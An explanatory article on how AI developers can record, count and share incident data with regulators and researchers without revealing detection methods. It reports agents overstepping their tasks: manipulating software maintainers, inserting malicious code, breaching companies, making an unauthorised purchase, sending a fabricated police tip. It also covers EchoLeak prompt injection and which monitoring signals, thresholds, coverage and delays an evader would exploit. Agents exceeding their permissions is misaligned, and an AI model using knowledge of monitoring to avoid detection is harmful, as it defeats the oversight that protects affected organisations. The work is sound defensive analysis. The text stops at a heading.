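# Sharing AI incident data with outside monitors without helping anyone evade detection

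## What is AI incident data, and who wants to see it?

AI incident data is the record of what goes wrong when people test and use AI systems, such as customers using a model to commit crimes, safeguards failing, or software agents acting outside their instructions. Developers hold much of this data because the activity passes through their servers. Other developers, governments, independent investigators and the public have reasons to want some of it, as do the people whose misconduct it records.

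Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a state actor that uses several accounts with one AI provider to run offensive cyber operations. In an invented version of this scenario, the provider's safety staff find and close thirty accounts that were all being used to break into the same shipping company's systems. The group behind them will probably move to another provider. A report that gave the network addresses behind the accounts and explained what made the staff suspicious would help the other provider find the group in its own logs. But if the group obtained the report, it would learn which habits to drop. Leaving out those details would make the report much safer to publish, but the other provider could do very little with it.

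### What counts as an incident

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or took a significant unauthorised action. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. An AI agent is a model with tools that let it act on other systems. A control incident is an incident in which an agent breaks the limits set by its task or by human oversight when neither its operator nor an attacker told it to.

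The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a control incident in July 2026. According to Information Security Buzz, its researchers ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. The models had access to the public internet, and some safety mechanisms were deliberately turned off. In 10 of the runs, agents acted outside the challenge. Among other things, they tried to manipulate the maintainers of real software and to get malicious code into an open-source project.

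Official bodies and researchers draw these lines in different places, mostly because they disagree about whether harm must have occurred. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, requires harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the OECD's definition, under which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, "directly or indirectly", to at least one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human or other legally protected rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Because harm must occur, the definition excludes near misses.

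*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that did harm or could have done, which includes near misses. It distinguishes incidents from "issues", which are flaws that exist in a system before any event makes use of them. For example, a gap in a provider's filters is an issue, and an incident occurs when the thirty accounts get through it. Wei and Heim offer this as a working definition and do not claim that it can be applied as it stands.

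The US government's October 2026 definition of an incident does not require harm. It appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI because of an executive order on official terminology, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The definition excludes actions an agent takes to obey a hostile command hidden in its input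 (a prompt injection), because those count as instructed. The agencies also keep near misses separate from incidents, whereas Wei and Heim count them as incidents.

The newer term "control incident" refers to an event in which an AI system is the source, while the older term "cybersecurity incident" refers to one in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers. But an agent that makes unauthorised payments or moves machinery without permission may cause a control incident without breaking into anything.

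The definition a developer chooses determines which events it counts, so two developers with identical logs could honestly publish quite different totals. If the staff closed the thirty accounts before the break-in did any damage, the break-in is an incident under Wei and Heim's definition but not under the OECD's. The agencies would count it as neither a control incident nor a near miss, because people told the model what to do. They would count the British test as a control incident whether or not any maintainer was fooled, while the OECD would count it as an incident only if harm followed.

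A co-founder of the security firm Mitiga criticises the agencies' definition from the victims' point of view in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He calls the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot. He also points out that none of the outside organisations on his list of victims, which include the model-hosting company Hugging Face, was training or testing an agent when it was affected. His firm sells security services, so he has a stake in a wider scope, but he has a point, because whether an agent had instructions matters much more to the engineers who must fix it than to the company whose server it broke into. NIST may close some of this gap. It is considering separate guidance on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, and that guidance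 would cover the thirty accounts.

### Five levels of detail

A developer can share data about the same event with outsiders in very different forms. The table shows the invented case in five of them, from most to least detailed.

| Level | What it holds | The thirty accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Raw record | The original log or transcript of what a user or an agent did | Every prompt and reply from one account, with login times, network addresses and payment details |
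| Case report | The staff's account of one incident from start to finish | Thirty accounts worked on the break-in for three weeks; how the staff noticed, what they checked, when they closed the accounts |
| Indicator | A specific trace by which others can recognise the same activity | One network address from which the group logged in |
| Described pattern | The method in general words, without the traces | "A group divided one break-in among many accounts" |
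| Aggregate | A count, rate or trend computed from many records | "We closed 410 accounts for cyber misuse this quarter" |

Readers can check less as they go down the table. Someone with the raw records can test every claim in the case report and recount the total, but someone with only the total can't verify it. In the British figures, for example, 10 runs out of 122 is about 8%, and Information Security Buzz puts the number of unsanctioned actions at 19, but these numbers alone don't show whether one model was responsible for all ten runs.

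The danger does not fall as steadily. Case reports usually contain the most detection detail, meaning information on how staff caught the incident: the signal they saw, the threshold that set off an alert, how much of the traffic they were watching, and how long it took. An indicator may be a single line of text, but a group that finds its own address on a list knows at once that someone has spotted it. Raw records also raise a problem unrelated to evasion, because they are full of personal and commercial information, some of it about people who did nothing wrong.

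The raw record of a control incident includes more than a chat log. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the agencies ask developers to preserve model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), intermediate versions from training, network logs, the agent's reasoning traces, and records of the actions the system refused to carry out.

### Who asks, and what they need to know

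Internal safety staff ask the broadest questions, since they need to know what happened, why, and whether it has stopped. They need the raw record and what Sidhu and colleagues call organisational context, such as who approved a recent change and which safeguards the company believed were in place. They need this context because the cause may be a decision that no log of the model's behaviour would show.

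The shipping company wants to know what the intruders reached and what it now has to repair. According to the National Law Review's summary, the agencies recommend that developers notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those used only to reach the final target, and give the affected parties' responders timelines and transcripts. Transcripts are raw records, so following this advice means sharing the most detailed level of data outside the developer, though only with a few readers. Notification can be slow. In one of the cases in the TechRadar article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach.

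Another developer wants to know whether the same people are using its systems. Indicators are the most direct way to find out, since its staff can search for them the same day. Described patterns take more work to apply but may still help after the group has changed its addresses. The hope behind such exchanges is an old one in cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* quotes Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, as saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection".

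Outside monitors are anyone outside the developer who checks its safety record. Regulators want to know whether the developer did what it should have done and whether the same thing is happening elsewhere. A case report helps a lot with the first question, but regulators need many reports in a common format to answer the second. CISA changed its form for ordinary cyber incidents in November 2026 partly so that it could connect related activity that would otherwise look like separate events. Government institutes with no power to punish want slightly different information. NIST and NSA invite voluntary reports of control incidents and near misses, and prefer reports that focus on what the agent did without permission and why.

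Independent investigators want to know whether the developer's account is true. They can't establish this from a case report, because the developer wrote it. They need raw records, ideally a sample they choose themselves, and enough knowledge of the monitoring to judge what it would have missed. Developers have the most reason to guard these details about detection. The agencies do recommend that outside auditors assess a developer's controls, monitoring and detection, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Investigators without such access have to work from press reports and public databases, which, as Wei and Heim note, often lack the information needed to learn from an incident.

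The public wants to know how often AI incidents happen, how bad they are, and whether they are getting worse. Aggregate figures and descriptions of patterns can answer most of these questions, provided someone trustworthy has checked them. The last of the ten practices is for developers to publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate, but the thirty-account group can also read anything they publish.

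### Sharing, reporting and response

Recipients get incident data by different routes, and people in the field tend to use their names interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation at the NIST workshop on 14 May, was an attempt to distinguish the routes. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

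In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum defines information sharing as the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. This exchange runs in several directions, depends on trust, and continues whether or not there has been a recent incident. In incident reporting, a developer notifies an authority about an event that meets fixed criteria, usually because a law or an order requires it, and the information flows one way. Incident response is the work of containing the incident and repairing the damage, often under severe time pressure. The developer's own staff do most of this work, with help from lawyers, forensic consultants or government agencies when needed.

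The developer can do all three with the thirty accounts within a week. It responds by closing them and warning the shipping company, shares by sending the network addresses to other developers, and reports by notifying the authority if the case crosses a legal threshold.

The Forum worries that companies will share less if joining a sharing group may trigger a duty to report, and that too broad a duty would bury serious cases among trivial ones. It would therefore generally leave near misses and other early warnings to voluntary channels. This argument is partly self-interested, since the Forum's members are the companies that a broad duty would bind. However, Wei and Heim reach a similar conclusion from a review of nine safety-critical industries in the United States, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. They find that systems that try both to teach lessons and to hold companies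 to account are rare in practice, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. They propose running separate systems side by side, one for each purpose, which keeps the accountability. Under the Forum's arrangement, by contrast, a regulator may learn of a near miss only if the developer chooses to mention it.

The Forum's members have had their own sharing agreement since March 2025. It covers model weaknesses, threats (including threat indicators) and dangerous capabilities, and recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum says the first year brought concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no figures and no example that an outsider could check.

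None of the three routes ends with the public. They also have no obvious place for an investigator who wants to check a developer's account against its records, although the Forum mentions researchers who take part in sharing and consultants who help the developer respond. The October practices, however, treat publication as a separate step from notifying governments and affected parties. How much detail to share by each route is less settled, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, still listed incident information sharing as future work.

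## How should a developer collect and count incidents?

A developer's published incident total can depend on choices staff make during a long internal process. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a purchasing agent that may compare offers but not place an order. Suppose a dental practice asks such an agent to compare prices for a replacement pump, and the agent buys one with the card details saved in the practice's browser. Under the US agencies' definition, this is probably a control incident, but someone still has to decide whether buying one pump is "significant".

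### From log entry to escalation

The developer has to log a run before anyone knows whether something went wrong with it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends logging the inputs and outputs of every component of the agent. Besides the model, these components include scaffolding, the code that assembles the model's prompts, passes its commands to tools and returns the results. From the conversation alone, staff couldn't tell, for example, whether faulty scaffolding had turned the model's request for a price into an order.

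CISA published a logging guide for US federal agencies in August 2026. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) reports the agency's warning that a fully connected log source can still be useless in an incident if the data arrives late, lacks key details, has unreliable timestamps or survives only as summaries. CISA also treats the output of AI tools as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events. So a developer can use a model to summarise each run, which may help staff find the pump order, but the developer needs to keep the original log as evidence.

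Under the October 2026 practices, logs should be tamper-resistant and out of agents' reach. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar would treat an agent's account of its actions as a claim to check against the log of the system it acted on. In the pump case, the supplier holds that log. Developers often can't do this check alone, because they can see what their agents requested but only the affected company can see what the requests did.

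Next, a monitor (a program or another model that checks activity) has to flag the run. The agencies recommend that developers define in advance what each agent may do, and watch the model, the scaffolding, the host machine and the network, according to the National Law Review. An order placed during a price comparison goes beyond what the agent may do. Conventional security tools might miss it because the agent used a real customer's browser and a valid card. Participants in NIST's May workshop raised this concern about unauthorised agent actions in general, ExecutiveGov reports. Monitors also flag a lot of harmless activity. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations, reports that the company's classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

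A human reviewer then reads the log and decides whether the customer had authorised the purchase. The agencies want people to verify the key facts, and they want models from a different family to cross-check them, presumably because related models may make the same mistakes. Reviewers should record why they dismissed a flag as well as why they confirmed one. Otherwise nobody can later find out how many real incidents they wrongly dismissed.

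The reviewer also rates severity. The agencies list severity scoring under preparation, so the developer should set the scale before an incident happens. It seems better to score actual and potential harm separately. A pump that the practice can return would rate low for actual harm, but the same fault in an agent with access to a hospital's budget could be expensive. In the British test, the maintainer refused the malicious code and investigators found no real-world harm, according to Eurasia Review. If the institute had rated only outcomes, those runs would have scored near the bottom of the scale.

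By now the purchase may have produced several reports: a flag for the order, another for the payment, and a complaint from the dentist. Staff have to merge them, and the total depends on the unit they count. The British researchers could count 19 actions, 10 runs or one badly contained evaluation. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 agent actions from the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models, which most people would call one incident. Counting by cause can reduce totals further. Irregular, a company that runs evaluations for AI developers, said that its customers' separate disclosures stemmed from one fault in one test scenario. A developer doesn't have to choose one unit if it stores actions, runs, incidents and causes as linked records and states which of them a published figure counts.

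Root-cause analysis comes next. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three categories:

- System factors are choices in training and design, such as feedback that rewarded the agent for completing purchases.
- Contextual factors are conditions of the particular task, such as a vague instruction to "sort out a new pump" or access to a card that a price comparison doesn't require.
- Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly, such as overlooking the instruction not to buy. The category describes behaviour and does not assume that the agent has a human-like mind.

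Each category suggests a different repair. Engineers could retrain the model, remove its access to saved cards, or change how the scaffolding presents instructions. The reasoning trace may help them choose, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its action. Even with full access, the cause may be unclear. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It concluded that several changes, which had looked beneficial separately, might have caused the problem together.

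Investigators also can't count on reproducing the event, because an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions. They can still replay the recorded run against the repaired controls, as the agencies recommend, to verify that the controls would now catch it.

Finally, someone decides who else must know. The product team can probably settle a case involving one pump with a refund. If other customers' agents have the same fault, the case should go to managers who can pause those agents, notify customers and contact the authorities. The agencies therefore ask developers to check similar agents whenever one fails.

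Developers can run such checks on old tests, but only if they still have the records. SC Media reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic reviewed the records of over 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. Of the affected organisations it managed to contact, two had not noticed.

### What a usable record contains

Ezell and colleagues recommend that the developer prepare an incident report it can share and keep a fuller record in case investigators ask for it.

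| Part of the record | In the incident report | In the retained file |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | A redacted log, or the parts that reveal nothing sensitive | All inputs and outputs of each component, reasoning traces, timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers |
| System | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, harmless settings such as random seeds | Training methods, evaluation results, a log of changes for each version |
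| Tools | Which tools the agent had, their versions, what they allowed it to do | Each call and its result, how the agent gained access, the tool's state before and after, errors |

In the pump case, the most useful entries are probably those showing what was in the shopping basket before and after the order, and who supplied the card details.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how little an outsider can establish without the retained file. Attackers could hide instructions in an email that made the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could list plausible causes from the public advisories, but they could not determine whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had told them apart and complied anyway. Those two failures might need different fixes.

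The table is designed for finding causes. To count incidents, the developer also needs to record when the event happened, when it came to light, when it passed review, which definition it meets, both severity scores, and links to related records. For near misses, Eurasia Review suggests recording the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. The developer also needs to record how it caught the event. That field is the most likely to help an evader, so staff should keep it in a separate section that they can remove before sharing the record.

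After a serious incident, the agencies want developers to preserve the agent's environment, weights and logs as far as the investigation requires. They also want developers to rebuild compromised environments, so staff need to copy the evidence before starting repairs. If the incident happened during training, the recovery must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect.

Poor records can make the response to an incident worse. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that responders who can't see the reasons for a system's decisions may not grasp how far an incident extends, and may suspend far more of the system than they need to.

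### How long to keep the records

The same logs contain customers' medical questions, business plans and passwords. MeriTalk reports that participants in the NIST workshop saw a conflict between preserving prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST may address the conflict when it updates its guidance on log management, but it has set no deadline. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the October practices with their privacy duties before an incident, because they won't have time during one.

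Ezell and colleagues report that, as of 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers contracts under which they stored nothing by default. It may be impossible to fully investigate incidents involving those customers, so Ezell and colleagues suggest strict rules on who can have such a contract.

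Thirty days is short compared with how long some incidents take to surface. In TechRadar, the Mitiga co-founder says that a fabricated tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies. He compares these delays with the 90 days for which companies typically keep the relevant logs. Only Google's delay exceeds 90 days, but OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia, which would then have had less than a week to save its evidence. CISA's baseline for federal agencies would have covered all three cases, since it requires logs to stay searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. But keeping every customer's conversations for a year would create an enormous store of private material that someone could steal or subpoena.

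Ezell and colleagues propose a default storage period for everyone, an extension when an investigation needs it, and longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend money. This compromise seems sensible, but if the developer extends storage mainly for runs that its monitors flagged, it will delete the records of incidents the monitors missed. It needs those records to learn how much its monitors miss. Keeping a small random sample of all runs for longer, with names removed and access tightly restricted, would solve much of this problem with a modest loss of privacy.

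### Learning from conversations in bulk

Another approach is to analyse conversations in groups, so that few people ever read one. This is the purpose of Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues describe in five steps:

1. A model extracts attributes from each conversation, such as its topic and language.
2. The system converts the topic descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar topics get similar numbers, and a standard algorithm (k-means) sorts them into groups.
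3. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short summary.
4. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from broad categories to narrow ones.
5. Analysts browse the result on a map.

Four measures protect privacy. The model leaves private details out of its description of each conversation. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few distinct accounts. The model also leaves private details out of the group summaries, and another model removes any group whose summary still contains some. The minimum on accounts is necessary because one person might have hundreds of conversations about the same illness. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a group too small to keep.

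Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, Anthropic found no private information in the final groups. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49. These are good results, but Anthropic produced them itself, and 5,000 conversations is a small sample for a service that handles millions of messages a day.

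Anthropic has also used Clio to find misuse that no single conversation would reveal. In one case, many accounts were requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but together they exposed a coordinated network, which Anthropic removed. For this kind of work, Anthropic turns off two protections that it keeps on for the results it publishes, the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

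Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Control incidents are rare. If a million runs contain 200 incidents of many different kinds, most kinds will fall below a minimum of 50. A developer could use Clio to count the runs that involve purchases, which is useful for calculating a rate, but Clio would probably miss the pump incident.

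Later work has cast doubt on Clio's privacy protections. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy that held invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from a public dataset. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the target conversations, and were almost never wrong when they claimed a result. The success rate fell as the dataset grew. The model that checks for leaks also missed major ones.

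In August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot that lets outside researchers study usage data through the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic reported that outside auditors had been unable to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed too weak an attacker, since the pilot itself gives more people a motive and an opportunity to attack. The audit is some evidence that users are protected, because it tested Anthropic's own system and the attack did not, but it shows only that those auditors failed to identify anyone.

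Tamkin and colleagues relied on tests because they thought it difficult to give a mathematical guarantee of privacy for written summaries. *Urania* (2025) offers such a guarantee with what it describes as the first differentially private method for summarising conversations. The method works partly by releasing only keywords that several conversations share.

### Reading a count

Suppose the purchasing agent's developer logs 1,000,000 runs in a quarter. Its monitors flag 400, and reviewers confirm a quarter of those, which gives 100 incidents. The detection rate is the share of real incidents that the whole process catches, including the human review. If it is 50%, the true number is about 200:

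true number ≈ confirmed incidents ÷ detection rate = 100 ÷ 0.5 = 200

In the next quarter, the developer confirms 160 incidents. A newspaper could accurately report a rise of 60%. But at least three quite different things could have happened:

| What changed | Runs | Real incidents | Detection rate | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first quarter) | 1,000,000 | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| The monitors improved | 1,000,000 | 200 | 80% | 160 |
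| Customers used the agent more | 1,600,000 | 320 | 50% | 160 |
| The agent became less reliable | 1,000,000 | 320 | 50% | 160 |

Confirmed incidents may increase because the agent is used more, the monitors improved, or the agent became less reliable. Better monitoring is to the safety team's credit, while a less reliable agent may need to be withdrawn. An outsider who sees only the confirmed total can't tell which of these happened. If they also have the number of runs, they can recognise growth in use, but they need the detection rate to distinguish better monitoring from a less reliable agent.

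Public databases have a worse version of the same problem. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the databases' counts mix the true frequency of harm, the amount of use, and the chance that someone notices and reports an event. The paper borrows corrections from disease surveillance, which adjust for late reports, divide by a measure of use and allow for media attention. The researchers had unusually good comparison data for self-driving cars, because California requires companies to report collisions and miles driven, but they still concluded that statistical models alone could not determine the risk. They recommend that experts use the figures to judge which broad phase a type of incident is in, such as rare, expanding or established.

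A developer can do better because it knows how many runs took place, but it still has to deal with delay. The media-reported car incidents took 170 days on average to enter the record, and the Philadelphia tip of 18 July would have been missing from any July total published in August. Developers should therefore date incidents by when they happened and revise old totals as late cases arrive.

The detection rate is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many incidents were missed. One method is to stage incidents and see how many the monitors catch, although staged incidents may be easier to spot than real ones. Another is to read a random sample of unflagged runs. In the first quarter of the example, there are 100 missed incidents among 999,600 unflagged runs, or about one in 10,000. A team that reads 10,000 of these runs should expect to find one missed incident, and has a 37% chance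 of finding none. To estimate the number of missed incidents to within about 20%, the team would have to read about 250,000 runs.

A cheaper option is to estimate the total number of incidents by comparing two monitors that work in different ways. If the first catches 100 incidents, the second catches 80, and 40 appear on both lists, then the second caught 40% of what the first found. If it also caught 40% of all incidents, the total is 200. This works only if the monitors miss incidents independently. If some incidents are hard for both to detect, the estimate will be too low.

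Whichever method it uses, the developer should give a range. If the detection rate is between 40% and 60%, 100 confirmed incidents imply between 167 and 250 in total.

An overall rate can also hide large differences between kinds of use. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's classifiers with a separate model's ratings and found that the classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in a group about writing extreme sexual and violent fiction, but only 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These aren't quite detection rates, since some conversations in each group may have been acceptable. But if detection rates differ by a factor of two, the total number of detected incidents can change when users shift from one kind of misuse to another, even if the monitors and the amount of misuse stay the same.

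Outsiders therefore need the detection rate, preferably for each type of incident. An evader would also want these figures, because they give the odds of getting caught.

### How small counts leak

Even without the detection rate, an evader can learn something from the counts. If the developer publishes a monthly table of customer misuse by type, someone who made three attempts at one type in March knows which figure to check, while other readers don't. If that figure is usually about 1 and rises to 4 in March, the developer probably caught all three attempts. If it stays at 1, the developer probably missed them. The same person would learn almost nothing from a total of 160, because a count of that size varies by about 13 from month to month by chance alone.

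Statistical agencies commonly suppress small cells, which means they replace any count below a threshold with a phrase such as "fewer than 10". The rest of the table can still reveal the hidden count. If the total is 160 and the other two rows are 97 and 59, anyone can subtract to recover the 4, so the developer must hide a second row or round the total. Suppression also removes the rare types of incident, which may be the most serious, so regulators would need to get these cases another way.

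Differential privacy adds random noise to the published figure. A method of publication M satisfies it, with privacy parameter ε (epsilon), if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's records, and for any set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Any result the developer publishes must be almost as likely without any one person's records as with them, and a smaller ε brings the two probabilities closer. For a count, the developer usually adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The scale of the noise is the most that one person can add to the count, divided by ε. If one person can add at most three attempts and ε = 1, the scale is 3.

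With this noise, the published figure is off by 3 on average and within 9 of the true count 95% of the time. A count of 160 will usually be published as a figure between 151 and 169, which is accurate enough for almost all readers. A count of 4 will usually come out between −5 and 13, and about 13% of the time it will be zero or less. But the noise also limits what someone can learn from the figure. If the person who made three attempts starts out thinking it equally likely that the developer caught all of them or none, no published figure can make them more than 73% sure of either.

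Adding noise to the published counts protects less as the developer publishes more of them. Someone who makes three attempts every month for a year can average the twelve published figures, which cancels out much of the noise. To prevent this, the developer must add more noise each month or publish less often.

It also depends on knowing who counts as one person. The group behind the thirty accounts could make three attempts from each, or 90 in all, and noise of scale 3 would not hide whether the developer had caught them. Noise of scale 90 would hide it but make the total of 160 useless to everyone else.

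Noise of scale 3 doesn't hide a trend either, because a trend involves many records and the noise is only large enough to hide about three. Regulators can still clearly see a rise from 100 to 160. But if many people switch to a new way of misusing the agent and the noisy total falls from 160 to 20, they can infer that the monitors no longer detect them, because they know they haven't stopped.

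## How can incident details help someone evade detection?

Someone who learns from a published figure that the monitors are missing them can carry on as before. If they learn that they were caught, they have to change something, and they will usually start with whatever is easiest to change. The group behind the thirty accounts could get new network addresses in minutes. New payment details would take longer, and the group would have to plan its work differently to stop dividing a break-in among many accounts. As long as it doesn't know what the staff noticed, it must change all of these or guess. If a report mentions the addresses, the group can change only those.

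### What the group doesn't already know

The group knows what it did, when and to whom, but not what the staff saw, so the riskiest facts to publish are usually about the monitoring rather than the crime. The developer's response is also a detection detail because it shows what happens after an alert. The table gives an invented example of each kind of detail.

| Detection detail | Example | What the group learns |
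|---|---|---|
| Signal | Several accounts paid with the same card | Which habit to drop |
| Threshold | Staff review an account after ten suspicious requests in a day | How much it can do without a review |
| Coverage | The monitor checks one conversation in five | The odds that anyone looks at a given attempt |
| Delay | Staff closed the accounts three weeks after the break-in began | How long a new account is likely to last |
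| Response | Staff closed every linked account at once | Whether losing one account puts the others at risk |

The harm, the date, the affected party and a cause that the developer has already fixed are usually much less useful for evading detection. A regulator would want to know that the break-in stopped the shipping company's work for two days, but that fact won't help the group with its next attempt. But naming the shipping company could reveal to the group that someone has connected the accounts to the break-in. A detailed account of the damage may also attract imitators, although that is a separate problem from evasion.

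It can be hard to tell whether a cause is fully fixed. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure*, an early study of attacks on software flaws, found that patched flaws attracted more attacks on average than secret flaws or published flaws without a patch. One likely reason is that attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was, while many users are slow to install it. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can repair it for every customer at once, which leaves attackers no time to exploit the flaw after the fix. But attackers may still have time if customers have downloaded the model, or if another developer's model has the same weakness. The developer should check for both before treating the cause as safe to describe.

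Nobody was hiding anything in the pump case, so an account of how staff noticed the order would help few people evade detection. But the same monitor may also watch for customers who are hiding something, and they can read the account too.

### The pyramid of pain

David Bianco's *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) ranks the traces that defenders look for by how hard they are for an attacker to replace. Bianco wrote it after the security firm Mandiant published a report, with seven technical appendices, on a hacking group. He thought almost no one was using the appendices effectively. Defenders were discussing the group's long list of domain names but paying little attention to the data on how more than forty of its tools behaved.

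The table lists traces from the easiest for an attacker to change to the hardest. The right-hand column extends Bianco's ranking to the thirty accounts and is not part of his original.

| Bianco's level | What it takes to change | Rough equivalent for the thirty accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes (short codes computed from a file) | Altering any bit of the file | The exact wording of a prompt |
| Network addresses | Very little; some attackers change them without noticing | The addresses from which the accounts log in |
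| Domain names | Registering and paying for a new one, then waiting up to a day or two | The email addresses and payment details behind the accounts |
| Traces on networks and machines | Working out what gave the tool away, then altering it | An odd habit in how the group's script formats its requests |
| Tools | Finding or writing a replacement and learning to use it | The software that divides the work among the accounts |
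| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Learning a new way of working | Dividing one break-in among many accounts |

Bianco advises defenders to act, when they can, on the traces that are hardest for attackers to change. His ranking also gives a rough idea of how long a detail stays useful after the evader has read it. A published address stops being useful once the group has moved to a new one, while a description of the tactic stays useful until the group has found another way to do the job.

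Publishing details near the top of the table can still be unsafe, because staff may recognise a tactic that is hard to change by a trace that is easy to change. Bianco gives the example of a tool for scanning websites that identifies itself with a line of text in which one space or semicolon is wrong. A defender can report the scanning without revealing much, but mentioning the stray semicolon tells the attacker exactly what to fix. Developers can often avoid this problem by describing the tactic and leaving out the trace.

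The difficulty of each change for attackers may also have shifted since 2013. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Google's Mandiant and argues that attackers change their infrastructure so quickly that defenders can no longer rely on fixed indicators alone. Mandiant's researchers have also seen malware that queries language models while it runs in order to avoid detection. If models make tools easy to rewrite, detecting tools will help defenders less than Bianco expected. Changing a whole way of working probably remains hard, but the ranking could change.

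### How harmless releases combine

Suppose the shipping company tells a trade magazine that the break-in began on 10 February. The developer writes in its quarterly report that staff closed the accounts on 3 March, and one of its engineers says at a conference that reviewers look at every serious alert within two days.

Each statement seems harmless alone, but the first two together reveal a three-week delay, and the third suggests that the decisive alert went off on or after 1 March. The group can then check its own notes for what it started doing around that date, and may well find the signal. No reviewer at the developer could have seen those notes, and the shipping company never asked the developer's permission to speak. Using subtraction to recover a suppressed count works the same way, except that all the pieces are in one table.

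Researchers who study bank monitoring have faced this problem. In *Searching for Smurfs*, Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023) tested whether money launderers knew the confidential alert thresholds of Spar Nord, a Danish bank. They kept the thresholds secret, used fake ones in their illustrations, and didn't say which two types of transaction they had studied. They also declined to print graphs of the real data, even with the scale changed, because the shape of the curve might help someone work out the types. They did publish the rounded number of transactions of each type and disclose that the bank had dropped one of the thresholds. Those facts are probably harmless, but someone had to consider them together to judge that.

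A developer can do the same by keeping a list of the detection details already public, including those other organisations have released, and checking each new release against it. It can also be less specific about facts that few readers need precisely. If the quarterly report had said only that the case ended "in the first quarter", the group would have had to look for the signal in several weeks of notes. These steps won't protect against combinations of details that nobody thinks of, and the developer can't take back what it has already released.

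### Who is reading

Casual abusers, such as a person with one account who wants something the model refuses to provide, rarely read incident reports and are unlikely to compare dates across documents. They might still use a simple number that the press repeats, such as ten requests a day. Organised attackers have the time to read everything and the accounts to test what they read, so they are the most likely to benefit from a subtle detail.

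Insiders can know how detection works without reading an incident report. Jensen and colleagues cite several cases of bank employees who helped criminals launder money, and warn that keeping thresholds confidential can give a false sense of security. An employee or contractor who reviews alerts for an AI developer could reveal a threshold in one message, and even careful redaction of public documents would not prevent this. Published text may also reach AI models through training or search, and a model could in principle behave differently where it predicts monitoring.

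### When the threshold is public

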